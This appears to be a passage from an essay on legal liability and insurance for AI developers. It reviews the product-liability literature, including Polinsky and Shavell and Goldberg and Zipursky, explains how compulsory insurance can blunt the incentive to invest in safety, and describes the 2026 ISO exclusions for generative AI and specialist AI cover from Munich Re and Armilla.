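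Like DuPont, AI developers sell a general-purpose product to thousands of businesses, and no single use may matter much to their revenue. If courts made developers liable for everything that small therapy apps do with their models, they might stop supplying those apps. That would protect some users from bad advice but deprive others of good advice. The 1998 exemption offers a compromise for developers that had no part in designing the app, though a model determines an app's behavior much more than a polymer determines a heart valve's.

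Liability can also have narrower effects. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that after lawsuits over a type of medical device, both the companies sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. The decline didn't spread to other types, and patenting didn't slow. In an earlier study, they found that states that limited doctors' malpractice liability had less medical device patenting afterwards, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer tools.

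Moderate, predictable liability probably does little harm to innovation and may help it, while a sudden threat of liability that nobody can estimate probably drives suppliers away. AI liability is currently closer to the unpredictable kind because so few courts have ruled on it. The Cato Institute's *Does product liability make us safer* adds that courts may be biased against new kinds of risk even when a new product is safer overall. For example, the developer of a medical chatbot that makes strange mistakes could lose lawsuits even if the chatbot makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

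### The argument over product liability

These studies mostly measure patents and research spending, which are weak evidence of how many people get hurt. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell doubted that liability to customers is worth its cost for many widely sold products.

Companies have reasons other than liability to sell safe products. In the containment example, a developer immune from liability would still buy the $60 million system if an accident would cost it more than $6 billion in lost sales. Regulators might also require the system. Liability improves safety only if it adds to these pressures.

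Polinsky and Shavell looked for safety improvements in industries where lawsuits had increased sharply. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product liability claims and legal defense in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine did not become safer. Statistical research on cars also found no measurable effect of liability on safety.

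Polinsky and Shavell also argue that lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate people. Many victims already have insurance, and for each dollar a victim receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. They compare this to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a handful of weak studies can't justify abandoning a body of law. Aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, because much of what keeps a plane safe also keeps it in the air, and vaccine makers had few alternative designs. Goldberg and Zipursky cite 1983 interviews in which executives at large companies said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although they often couldn't tell from it what to change. They also believe that people injured by a defective product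 deserve a way to hold its maker responsible, whatever the effect on accident rates.

The best practical argument for liability is that the other pressures on developers to spend on safety partly depend on lawsuits. Customers can't avoid a danger they haven't heard of, and reporters and regulators sometimes learn of one through a lawsuit. The documents from the trials over Instagram are a recent example.

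In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They also point out that their critics cite no study showing that product liability reduced accidents and barely discuss its cost. Both points are fair, but a small reduction in accidents would be hard to detect in national statistics, so the lack of such a study is weak evidence that liability does nothing.

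Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning supports more liability for AI than for cars or drugs. They doubt the value of liability most where customers understand the risks and regulators are strong. Parents can't easily judge how a chatbot will respond to a suicidal teenager, and developers can release a chatbot in the US without the kind of federal approval a new drug needs. Polinsky and Shavell also consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers can't punish a company by no longer buying from it. A company hacked by someone else's AI agent is in the same position as the fishermen.

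### What insurers are doing

Insurance can make up for a developer's lack of money, but it can also remove the reason to be careful. Suppose a law makes the $4 billion developer buy $10 billion of coverage. If the insurer can check for the containment system, a fair premium is $200 million a year without it and $100 million with it, so the developer buys the system. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the developer skips the system.

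In that second case, compulsory insurance could make things worse. Without insurance, the developer would have reason to buy a cheaper system that cost $30 million and had the same effect, because it would save $40 million in expected damages. With full coverage and a fixed premium, the system would save the developer nothing. Shavell expected insurers to be good at checking for safety devices and bad at checking behavior, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its staff.

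Few developers or deployers would buy that much coverage voluntarily. For the developer worth $4 billion, 60% of the premium would cover damages it could never pay anyway.

Many insurers are now trying to avoid AI risk. Ordinary business policies used to cover harm from AI by default because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers worry about one error producing thousands of claims at once. For example, a badly calibrated AI inspection system could approve a factory's whole run of faulty parts. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

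In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard insurance forms in the US, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
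| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under product liability coverage |

By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, but it was too early to know how many customers would get them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

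A few companies sell coverage specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 a startup called Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay if a chatbot performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. Erin Kenneally, quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says most businesses haven't bought AI policies. Her company sells evidence to insurers, so she benefits if they see a gap in the market.

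Developers' own insurance looks small next to the possible damage. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover just 3% of the damage from the $10 billion accident in the example.

No public data seems to show that safer AI companies pay lower premiums. Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If so, insurers can't simply reuse their checklists for hacking risk. Amir and colleagues propose tying premiums for AI legal services to measured performance, with insurers continuously monitoring for errors. This approach may suit AI better than most human work, because an insurer can run the same test on a model thousands of times. But the developer may update the model a week later,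 and the insurer would then have to retest it.

Insurance exclusions can improve safety because a hospital that has to pay for AI mistakes itself has more reason to test a model before using it. But a small clinic may just take the risk, and a patient whom the model injures could then win in court and collect very little. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help develop an AI insurance market for a different reason, which is to keep cautious businesses from avoiding AI altogether.
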